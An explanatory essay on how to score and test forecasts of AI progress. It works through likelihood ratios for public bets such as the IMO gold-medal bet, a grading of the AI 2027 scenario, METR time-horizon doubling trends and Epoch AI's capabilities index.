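Christiano measured the result in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A gold medal was twice as probable under Yudkowsky's forecast as under Christiano's, so it would count as one bit in Yudkowsky's favour. Four years without a gold medal had a probability of 0.92 under Christiano's forecast and 0.84 under Yudkowsky's, so that outcome would count as about an eighth of a bit in Christiano's favour. Starting from even odds between the two forecasts, a gold medal would raise the probability of Yudkowsky's forecast to 67 per cent, while four years without one would raise the probability of Christiano's to only 52 per cent.

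If 16 per cent was the right probability, Yudkowsky could expect to gain only about 0.05 bits of evidence from the bet. He would need nearly 90 independent bets like this one to reach odds of 20 to 1. Christiano wrote that such updates are slow and that he would have preferred a larger portfolio of bets.

He also said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very rapid rise in AI capabilities, from 30 to 50 per cent. Both changes would roughly double the odds. If the probability of a gold medal is 8 per cent, the absence of one should lower his 25 per cent to about 23.7, because the weighted average of the two updated probabilities must equal the original.

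A reader objected that doubling Yudkowsky's credibility relative to Christiano's because of their bet was far too much, since neither had studied the question closely, and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed, saying that the bet compared a few hours of thought by each of them, whereas people want to know whose theory of AI is right. He added that it tested an intuition about a field he had never worked in, and that it had little bearing on whether trends in AI continue because the field had almost no trend to extrapolate.

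Another reader, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, thought Christiano had misjudged what a gold medal requires. Machines can solve many geometry and some algebra problems by brute force. In a favourable year such as 2015, a specialised program might score 35 out of 42 points without coming close to solving the hardest problem. A failed forecast could therefore be due to this auxiliary assumption about the contest rather than to a wrong view of AI progress, as with the Duhem–Quine problem in physics.

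In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. The prediction market on the question resolved to yes and Christiano confirmed the result, so Yudkowsky earned his one bit of credit for the forecast.

Christiano had separately given a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of the four contests, and none did. He counted problem 6 as the hardest, unless it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, in which case he counted problem 3. This exception applied in 2024, when Google's AlphaProof solved problem 6 but not problem 3. In 2025 neither company's model solved problem 6. Christiano had said beforehand that a gold medal without the hardest problems would change his mind in the same direction, but by less.

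*We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, argues that the medals AI models won at the International Mathematical Olympiad revealed little about AI capabilities. Epoch relied on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The five problems the models solved were rated between 5 and 25, and in May Google had already reported solving one rated 30. The sixth was rated 50, which only two other Olympiad problems since 2000 had reached. The result was therefore to be expected under almost any view of AI's mathematical ability still plausible in July 2025. Epoch did think the models had become more reliable, because they solved all five problems with only one submission.

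Before the contest, Epoch AI (2025) estimated a 5 per cent probability that a language model would either find a creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6, which are usually the hardest. Both models solved problem 3, so the event occurred as worded. But problem 3 was only of medium difficulty that year, and Epoch saw no sign of unusual creativity in the solutions, so the models had not done what Epoch had thought unlikely.

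Epoch's conclusion is compatible with giving Yudkowsky his bit of evidence, because we should score a forecast using what people knew when it was made, but update our beliefs after the contest only on what was new. When Yudkowsky made his forecast, nobody knew that AlphaProof would solve three Olympiad problems in 2024 and a related system would solve a fourth. By July 2025 people had already seen most of the evidence, so the contest added little.

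### A bet against short timelines

In April 2022 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu responded to an online post that gave a probability of more than 30 per cent to AI reaching "extremely dangerous" capabilities within three to seven years. They thought this claim was greatly overstated. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet up to $1,000 that AI developers would reach no more than one of these seven milestones:

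- a score above 80 per cent on every task in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects
- a score above 90 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator
- a score above 80 per cent, at the first attempt, on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming benchmark
- a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad
- a training run for a single model that used more than 10^30 operations or $1 billion worth of hardware
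- a robot that reliably gets dishes washed and puts them away at close to human speed
- a self-driving Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

They offered even odds for 1 January 2026 and 3 to 1 in their favour for 1 January 2030. One person took the first bet, with $500 on each side. Another took the second, risking $1,500 to win $500.

Readers noticed that this was an awkward test of the original claim. To bet against Barnett on 2030, someone had to think developers had more than a 75 per cent chance of reaching two milestones. A person who gave dangerous AI a 30 per cent chance could reasonably decline. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of dangerous AI and should therefore be much more probable, but he didn't show that their probability should exceed 75 per cent. People who expect a catastrophe also have little use for money they would win in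 2030, so their refusal to bet is weak evidence that they don't believe their own forecasts. Barnett expected to lose the 2030 bet, but he took it because at those odds he needed only a 25 per cent chance of winning to break even.

Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023 and Besiroglu on 23 December 2023, both more than two years before the first deadline. Barnett had not yet strictly lost, but he thought he very likely would. About three years after the offer, a reader counted the benchmark and mathematics milestones as met, but not the robot or Tesla milestones. Barnett still suspected that he had been right about the robot.

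In 2022, after a large jump in scores on MATH, Barnett had already lowered his chance of winning the 2026 bet to about 50 per cent. But he brought his median date for human-level AI forward by only a few years, because he concluded that the benchmark was surprisingly easy, not that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics. He had looked through the dataset for the first time and found many routine exercises, which he later estimated made up about 80 per cent of it. He also noticed that the previous best score, 6.9 per cent, came from a version of GPT-2, a small and old model.

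Barnett's reply can be expressed as a change in one likelihood. Suppose he gave short timelines a prior of 10 per cent, and thought that reaching two milestones by 2026 was 95 per cent likely under short timelines and 40 per cent likely under long ones. Reaching them would then raise the probability of short timelines to 21 per cent. If he now realises that the milestones were easy, and 90 per cent likely under long timelines too, the probability rises only to 10.5 per cent. A reader argued that Barnett should still shorten his timelines, because the low earlier score meant that models were already better at mathematics than people had realised. The reader proposed a second bet with a harder replacement for MATH, but Barnett declined.

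Barnett's explanation is credible because anyone can inspect the dataset. But he inspected it only after a result that surprised him, and he later found fault with nearly all of the milestones. Someone who concludes that each milestone was easy once AI reaches it can keep believing in long timelines indefinitely. Barnett, however, moved his median date for AI that radically transforms human life from about 2070 to 2047, though he rejected another reader's argument that losing the bet should make him expect dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029. Reaching the milestones was probable if timelines are short, but it does not show that they are, because it could have been probable under long timelines too.

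### Grading *AI 2027*

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and develop superintelligence by the end of 2027. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario.

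A pace of 1 means that a quantity changes as fast as it does in the scenario, and a pace of 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025 and $500 billion in October. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion in June. The real increase therefore took about six months instead of two, a pace of roughly one third. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year compared with $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, the best score rose from 72 per cent to 74.5 per cent by mid-2025, compared with 85 per cent in the scenario.

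The combined figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. The authors averaged over categories, which gave between 58 and 66 per cent. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. They preferred categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they considered less informative about AI capabilities. That is a sensible reason, but the choice changes the forecast date. If we stretch the scenario from April 2025 onwards, AI begins to automate research at the end of 2027 at a pace of 65 per cent, and in about May 2027 at 84 per cent.

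A low pace can also come from a wrong starting value. The scenario's figures for how much AI speeds up AI research scored especially badly. According to a comment on Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, this was mostly because the authors had revised their estimate of the speed-up's size, not its growth rate. When they wrote the scenario, they had not seen a randomised trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said that the speed-up had grown significantly during 2025 and that the grade was arguably too harsh.

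The authors also graded the scenario's descriptions of the AI industry and found most of them on pace. Some of these successes are weak evidence for the scenario. It described companies training their models to follow written specifications, but the authors acknowledge that companies already did this when the scenario appeared, so every rival forecast would have predicted it too. Other descriptions were wrong. The scenario put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but the authors estimated the real lead at no more than two months.

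The forecasters have revised their timelines in both directions since they published the scenario, first lengthening them during 2025. Kokotajlo then moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead reported that their timelines had become slightly shorter again and that they felt somewhat more confident because of improved modelling and better evidence.

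A pace below 1 counts against the scenario but not necessarily against its authors' forecast, because the scenario describes only one of the many possible futures over which a forecast spreads probability. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland says the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and that more detail makes a story less likely to be true. The scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication, the team's timelines were already longer than 2027, according to a post by Kokotajlo quoted in *The Guardian* and relayed by Antena 3's Romanian news report *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. In the discussion of *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, an earlier check by an outsider, a team member gave the team's medians at that time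 as roughly 2028 to 2033.

If a scenario contains 20 independent details, each with an 80 per cent chance of coming true, the chance that all of them come true is only about 1 per cent. On average, four will fail, and the chance of ten or more failing is about 0.3 per cent. But the details of *AI 2027* are not independent. If AI research goes more slowly than the scenario assumes, many of the predictions will fail together, so we should not count each failure as separate evidence. Summarising the failures as a single estimate of the pace of progress relative to the scenario avoids some of this double counting.

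However, to know how strongly a pace of 65 per cent counts against the forecast, we would need the probability of so slow a pace under that forecast and under a rival one. Someone who expected powerful AI in 2050 might have predicted much slower progress in 2025, in which case the same pace would count in favour of Kokotajlo.

In November 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam gave a more critical assessment in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He uses OpenAI's figures for the length of real internal research tasks that its AI systems complete 80 per cent of the time. This length grew far more slowly between June and October than the scenario implies. Naam draws on internal data from OpenAI and Google about actual work, which is messier than the benchmark tasks forecasters usually rely on, but the task-length figures cover only OpenAI over a few months. They are stronger evidence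 against the idea that benchmark gains carry over directly to research than against any particular date for advanced AI.

### Scoring many forecasts at once

Forecasters can learn more from a set of smaller predictions with stated probabilities. In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra made ten predictions about what AI could do by the end of the year. In each of five areas she chose an easier task, which she gave about an 80 per cent chance, and a harder one, which she gave about 20 per cent. She reviewed the predictions in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

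| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status on 13 August | Harder task (20%) | Status on 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding with 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a film of festival standard | Not done, but possible by December |
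| Making games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Done "in spirit" |

Cotra's probabilities implied an expected total of five successes by December, four on the easier tasks and one on the harder ones. By mid-August, about 60 per cent of the way through the period, AI had achieved four on a generous count. If successes came at a steady rate, she would have expected three by then. We have to compare the count with that figure because only successes can be confirmed before the deadline. Cotra estimated that AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had predicted.

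The count also depends on whether AI has written a journal paper, which is disputed. AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open mathematical questions, but several people told Cotra that the agents could not explain their results well enough to write the papers. If a more optimistic forecaster had given the journal paper a probability of 50 per cent, counting it as done would favour that forecaster over Cotra by 2.5 to 1. If it were still undone in December, the result would favour Cotra by 1.6 to 1. How "write a paper" is defined therefore matters more than either of the easier tasks that AI clearly completed, since even a forecaster who had been certain of one of those would gain only 1.25 to 1 over Cotra.

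Cotra did not automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme developments, such as AI taking over AI research. She had chosen the ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI. AI's success at them is therefore only moderately more likely if an extreme development is near than if it is not.

The same difficulty arose in a larger survey, in which the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast developments in 2025. Epoch AI compared the median answers with what happened.

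| Question | Value at the time of the survey | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
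| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted benchmark results fairly well but underestimated revenue by almost half. They were not representative of the public, since half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Those who expected such machines later scored slightly better than those who expected them by 2030, but the difference was not statistically significant.

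The survey therefore provides almost no evidence about which group is right. Epoch explains that people can have long timelines because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to broader abilities, rather than because they expect scores to rise slowly. If two people forecast the same scores, the likelihood ratio between their views is 1 whatever the scores turn out to be, even if their dates for advanced AI are decades apart. Evidence that favors one view over the other would have to come from a question on which their forecasts differ. Revenue might be one, but both groups could have missed the growth for the same reason.

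### Anthropic's prediction for early 2027

In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work independently for days or weeks. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, tries to make this testable. Redwood is an AI safety research organisation. According to the post, powerful AI should be able to do three things:

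- carry out AI research and development with essentially no human help
- do the remote work involved in research and development at almost any single company, in most scientific fields
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

The post's author would consider the prediction clearly false if AI systems obviously could not do any of these by the start of July 2027. The author gave powerful AI by early 2027 a probability of about 6 per cent and assumed that Anthropic's was about 50 per cent, since Anthropic did not state one. If we start from even odds between the two forecasts, failure would lower the probability of Anthropic's forecast to 35 per cent, and success would raise it to 89 per cent. The author accepts that one missed forecast at 50 per cent justifies only a limited update, but wants those who made it to admit it if they are wrong.

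To avoid waiting until 2027, the post works backwards to what we should see earlier if the prediction is right. It compresses the later part of *AI 2027* to 60 per cent of its length.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Engineering work inside the company that AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Most tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Most tasks that take two weeks |
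| September 2026 | About 5 times | Most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | Not stated | Virtually all research engineering |

These milestones are Redwood's, not Anthropic's, and they assume fairly smooth progress. If AI misses them, someone could still defend the prediction by saying that a breakthrough will make up the difference. The post treats that as a separate and improbable claim, because it estimates that breakthroughs large enough to change the trend happen about once a decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier predicted that AI would write 90 per cent of code by September 2025, which the post judges not to have happened. Even if it had, lines of code would have been a poor measure, because Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of only 20 to 40 per cent when AI already wrote much of their code.

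Later evidence is mixed. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* revises an earlier expectation that progress in 2026 would be slightly slower than in 2025, and now expects it to be considerably faster. The timeline placed the ability to build very large programs whose correctness is easy to check in October or November 2026, and the paper's title describes a similar ability. Naam's figures from OpenAI suggest that AI has made much slower progress on ordinary research work, but because they come from a different company, they do not directly test what AI can do inside Anthropic.

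Anthropic's description of powerful AI also combines abilities that could arrive at different times. Amodei's examples include proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels. In *AI #196* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic's Claude and a human mathematician had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The same newsletter called AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing. If the proof holds up, it is strong evidence against the view that AI would not do original mathematics by now. It is weaker evidence that AI will pass Redwood's three tests by July 2027, because AI could excel at mathematics years before it can do most remote jobs.

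## Testing a single trend line of AI progress

We may have to wait years to test a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive, but we can check a trend line whenever a company releases a new model. The best-known trend line in AI concerns the *time horizon*, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled human) that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the measurements. We want to test the hypothesis that the time horizon doubles at a constant rate.

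### How METR measures the time horizon

METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate. An AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the successes and failures:

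P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, and METR chooses h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the probability of success is 1/2, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. The parameter β determines how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. If β is 0.8, the model has an 80 per cent chance of completing a task about 18 per cent as long as h.

The time horizon describes how difficult a task an AI system can complete. In a post for METR (2026), one of the measure's main authors warns that many people mistake it for how long the system can work by itself and overstate its precision.

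METR plots the logarithm of each record-setting model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, which corresponds to a constant doubling time. In its first paper, published in March 2025, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) remeasured 14 of the models on a larger set of tasks. The table gives the doubling times, with 95 per cent intervals where METR reported them.

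| Period | Original 170 tasks | *Time Horizon 1.1*, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The later the period starts, the shorter the doubling time, which suggests that progress has accelerated. But the choice of tasks also affects the rate. With the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, although the models had not changed. This effect does not show in the first row because METR did not retest the three oldest models and used their original values in both columns.

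Estimates for short periods are especially unstable. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Five months later, METR estimated a doubling time shorter than either for the whole period since 2024, even on the original tasks.

### A test on a later model

Suppose that someone adopted the seven-month doubling time as a hypothesis in early 2025. We can take it as 207 days. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later, on 5 February 2026. The hypothesis predicts that a record-setting model would by then have a horizon of

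60 minutes × 2^(346/207) = 3.2 hours

A doubling time of 89 days predicts about 15 hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours.

This looks like strong evidence against the 207-day hypothesis. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which excludes the predicted 3.2 hours. The starting value is also uncertain, with an interval of 32 to 106 minutes. If we treat the two errors as independent and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the result is about 2.5 standard deviations from the prediction. That gives a p-value of about 0.01 and a likelihood ratio of roughly 25 to 1 in favour of the 89-day hypothesis.

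However, we chose the starting point after seeing the result. The next table makes the same prediction for Opus 4.6 from five starting points.

| Starting model | Horizon in minutes | Doubling every 207 days | Every 131 days | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 | 2.0 hours | 15.8 hours | before the period fitted |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 60 | 3.2 hours | 6.2 hours | 14.8 hours |
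| o3 (April 2025) | 121 | 5.4 hours | 9.6 hours | 20 hours |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 214 | 6.6 hours | 9.3 hours | 14.7 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 320 | 6.8 hours | 7.9 hours | 9.4 hours |

OpenAI's o3 came out only seven weeks after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If we start from o3, the 207-day hypothesis predicts 5.4 hours, just inside the interval for Opus 4.6.

The comparison also unfairly favours the 89-day hypothesis. METR estimated that rate from models released up to November 2025, so the estimate already included most of the growth we are using to test it. Only the growth in the 73 days between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 is new, and it favours 89 days over 207 by a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 to 1.

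All five predictions in the 131-day column fall inside the interval for Opus 4.6. The result is therefore evidence against one particular rate, at least from some starting points, but not against the idea that the rate has been constant since 2023. To test whether the rate has been constant, we have to compare rates in different periods.

### How much the estimate itself can move

The figures in the test are not strictly comparable either. In March 2026 METR removed a statistical penalty that had made its fitted curves too shallow. This lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and had less effect on earlier ones. The starting values in the table predate the correction, but the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 includes it. METR's original estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours, as Aigazine reported. The 89-day hypothesis, starting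 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, predicts almost exactly 14.5 hours.

In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) tried other reasonable ways of calculating the horizon. Opus 4.6's horizon drops to 7 hours 11 minutes if METR counts only its private tasks, which is closer to the 131-day prediction from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than to the 89-day one. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the difference comes from a few optimisation problems that this model is especially good at.

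The estimated horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. Better performance lowered the estimate because occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which stretches it towards long tasks.

METR is also least certain about the length of long tasks. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January suite, only 5 had times from people, and METR had estimated the rest. METR finds that 80 per cent of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so the tasks that appear longest probably include many overestimates. One rough calculation suggests that correcting for this would reduce the best models' horizons by about 30 per cent, though METR can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60 per cent.

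Errors in the horizons do not necessarily distort the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. If every task is half as long as METR thinks, every horizon halves and the slope stays the same. An error that affects long tasks more than short ones would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had introduced such an error by giving its harder tasks to more skilled people.

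Cotra made her forecast in advance, which avoided the problem of choosing a starting point afterwards. On 14 January 2026 she gave a median of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. By March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too low. If we start from 12 hours in February, even a 207-day doubling time leads to 36 hours by the end of December. But METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with the *Time Horizon 1.1* tasks. Almost all of Cotra's central range lies above that limit, so we could not have used those tasks to check how accurate her forecast was.

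### Several curves through the same points

METR chose an exponential trend because it fitted the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR did not fit a logistic curve, which grows exponentially at first and then levels off. The horizons have shown no sign of levelling off so far, and small changes in the early data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. These are good reasons not to estimate a ceiling from these data, but they don't show that growth has no ceiling.

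The same difficulty arises with curves that grow faster than an exponential. The timeline model behind *AI 2027* used the 80 per cent time horizon. Its authors gave about 40 per cent probability to a constant doubling time and about 40 per cent to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. In a long critique published in 2025, a computational physicist worked out the formula that this description implies:

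H(t) = H0 × (1 − αt / T0)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

Here H0 is the initial horizon, T0 is the first doubling time, and α is the fraction by which each doubling time shrinks. Their central values were 15 minutes, 4.5 months and 0.1. With these values, the horizon becomes infinite after T0/α, or 45 months. It would take the same time if the initial horizon were a nanosecond.

The critic's main complaint was that "superexponential" can describe any of the infinitely many curves that grow faster than an exponential. Evidence of a recent acceleration does little to support this particular one. The table compares this curve with a constant doubling time and with a temporary boost, after which the doubling time returns to seven months.

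| Time from the start | Constant 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter | 4.5 months for a year, then 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year before | 2.4 minutes | 3.2 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| Start | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| One year after | 95 minutes | 115 minutes | 95 minutes |
| Two years after | 10 hours | 38 hours | 5 hours |
| Three years after | 64 hours | 9,900 hours | 17 hours |

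For the first two years shown, the curves differ by much less than the uncertainty in METR's estimates, which is often a factor of two in either direction. Two years later, the highest prediction is almost 600 times the lowest. We could not tell from the early data which curve to extrapolate.

One reason given for expecting progress to accelerate along a superexponential curve was that companies now release models sooner after training them. The critic replied that this was evidence against such a curve. If GPT-4 existed for seven months before its release and a recent model for only one, more time passed between the two models than their release dates suggest, so progress was slower than it looks.

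Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, checked the critique for errors before publication. He agreed with some of it, said that he would remove the argument about release dates, and disagreed on questions of method and philosophy. His updated version treated the rate at which doubling times shrink as uncertain instead of fixing it at 10 per cent. The AI Futures Project published a further revision in December 2025. The authors could also defend the formula as an approximation over a short period, since the model switches to another method once AI reaches a given horizon. That deals with the infinite values, but to choose between the columns of the table, they would still need an argument that doesn't rely on fit.

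Some forecasts from such curves fail early. In the discussion of *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a reader noted that GPT-5 had an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025, while the superexponential line on an *AI 2027* graph reached 4 hours by the end of that year. The reader called this strong evidence against the model. It is evidence against that line, but a curve can accelerate without rising that fast; with the central values above, the formula gives only about 65 minutes after nine months.

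### What a poor fit leaves open

If later measurements ruled out every constant doubling time, we could reject the hypothesis as a description of METR's measurements without knowing why it failed, as in a predictive check. But we would not know from the poor fit what to expect next. Growth might return to its old rate if companies had begun training models for long tasks and had used up the easy gains, or it might continue to accelerate if AI was speeding up AI research. To choose between these forecasts, we would need to identify the cause of the change by measuring something other than past horizons that the two causes would affect differently.

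A poor fit might also come from the scale. METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily elsewhere. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. An AI whose ability improved steadily would appear to improve faster between 2 and 30 minutes.

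The easy stretch can't account for the faster growth in 2025. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the horizon rose from 3.5 to 60 minutes, doubling about every 174 days. Three of those four doublings fell within the easy stretch. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled about every 113 days, and all of that growth was above 30 minutes, outside that stretch. If Fithian is right, the underlying acceleration was larger than it appears from the horizons.

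### A break in Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI tested a similar hypothesis on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. It first fitted a single straight line to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. As an alternative, it fitted two straight lines that meet at a break. Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible dates for the break and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest errors. The index rose by about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 points a year afterwards.

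We worked back from Epoch's figures and found that the data are about 100 times more likely with the broken line than with the single one. The broken line has two more adjustable quantities, the break date and the second slope, so it was bound to fit at least as well. Epoch corrected for this with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which divides the likelihood ratio by the square root of the number of data points for each additional quantity. Here that means dividing by 17 in total, which leaves a Bayes factor of 5.7 in favour of a break.

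Even this figure overstates the evidence for a break, because the date was picked from the data. Chance will produce some bends in a series with a constant underlying slope, and a search over thousands of dates will find the largest. BIC treats the break date as an ordinary unknown quantity. But if there was no break, there is no date to estimate, so the usual justification for BIC's correction does not apply. A standard F-test, which compares the errors left by the two fits, would give a p-value of about 0.007 if Epoch had named 8 April 2024 in advance, and gives about 0.03 if we count the date as one more ordinary unknown.

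Epoch also drew 2,000 random samples from its data, with replacement, and the broken line had the better BIC in about 80 per cent of them. This shows that the result does not depend on one or two models. But the samples come from data that already contain the break, so they don't measure how often the search would find one in a straight trend. We could measure that by simulating many series with a constant slope, searching each for its best break, and counting how often the break improves the fit as much as it does in the real data.

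The date is uncertain, with a 90 per cent interval from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch linked the acceleration to reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem before answering. The first of these, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024, just after the interval ended. This timing does not necessarily refute the explanation, because Epoch required its two lines to meet. If reasoning models caused a sudden jump in scores, the best-fitting lines might bend before the jump to get closer to the higher scores.

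Showing that a model with a break fits better than a single line also doesn't establish that there was a break, since a smooth curve that bends upwards could fit better than the line too. Epoch AI said that it had not tested smooth exponential growth, and it has acknowledged elsewhere that real accelerations may be gradual.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of AI progress. It fitted each curve to the earlier data, scored it on how well it predicted the following six months, and repeated this as more data became available. This makes a flexible curve less likely to score well just by fitting noise. On three measures, including METR's time horizon, separate lines for reasoning models and for other models predicted best. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch could not give a precise growth rate. On the fourth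 measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

The three measures that accelerated all rely heavily on programming or mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and have concentrated their training. They also measure many of the same models, so we should not count them as three independent confirmations.

Researchers have since reported another acceleration. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate used Anthropic's version of Epoch's index and included unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same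 slope before and after, could explain the results for the public models alone, but he thinks this explanation fails once the unreleased models are included. The public models alone therefore provided much weaker evidence against a constant rate.

### Readings for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR can raise the limit on what it measures by adding longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents new results from METR's evaluations of public models. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but the models did less well on tasks that required judgement. New tasks can also change the estimated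 trend, as they did in January, so a bend in the trend that appears when METR changes its tasks is weak evidence that AI progress has changed.

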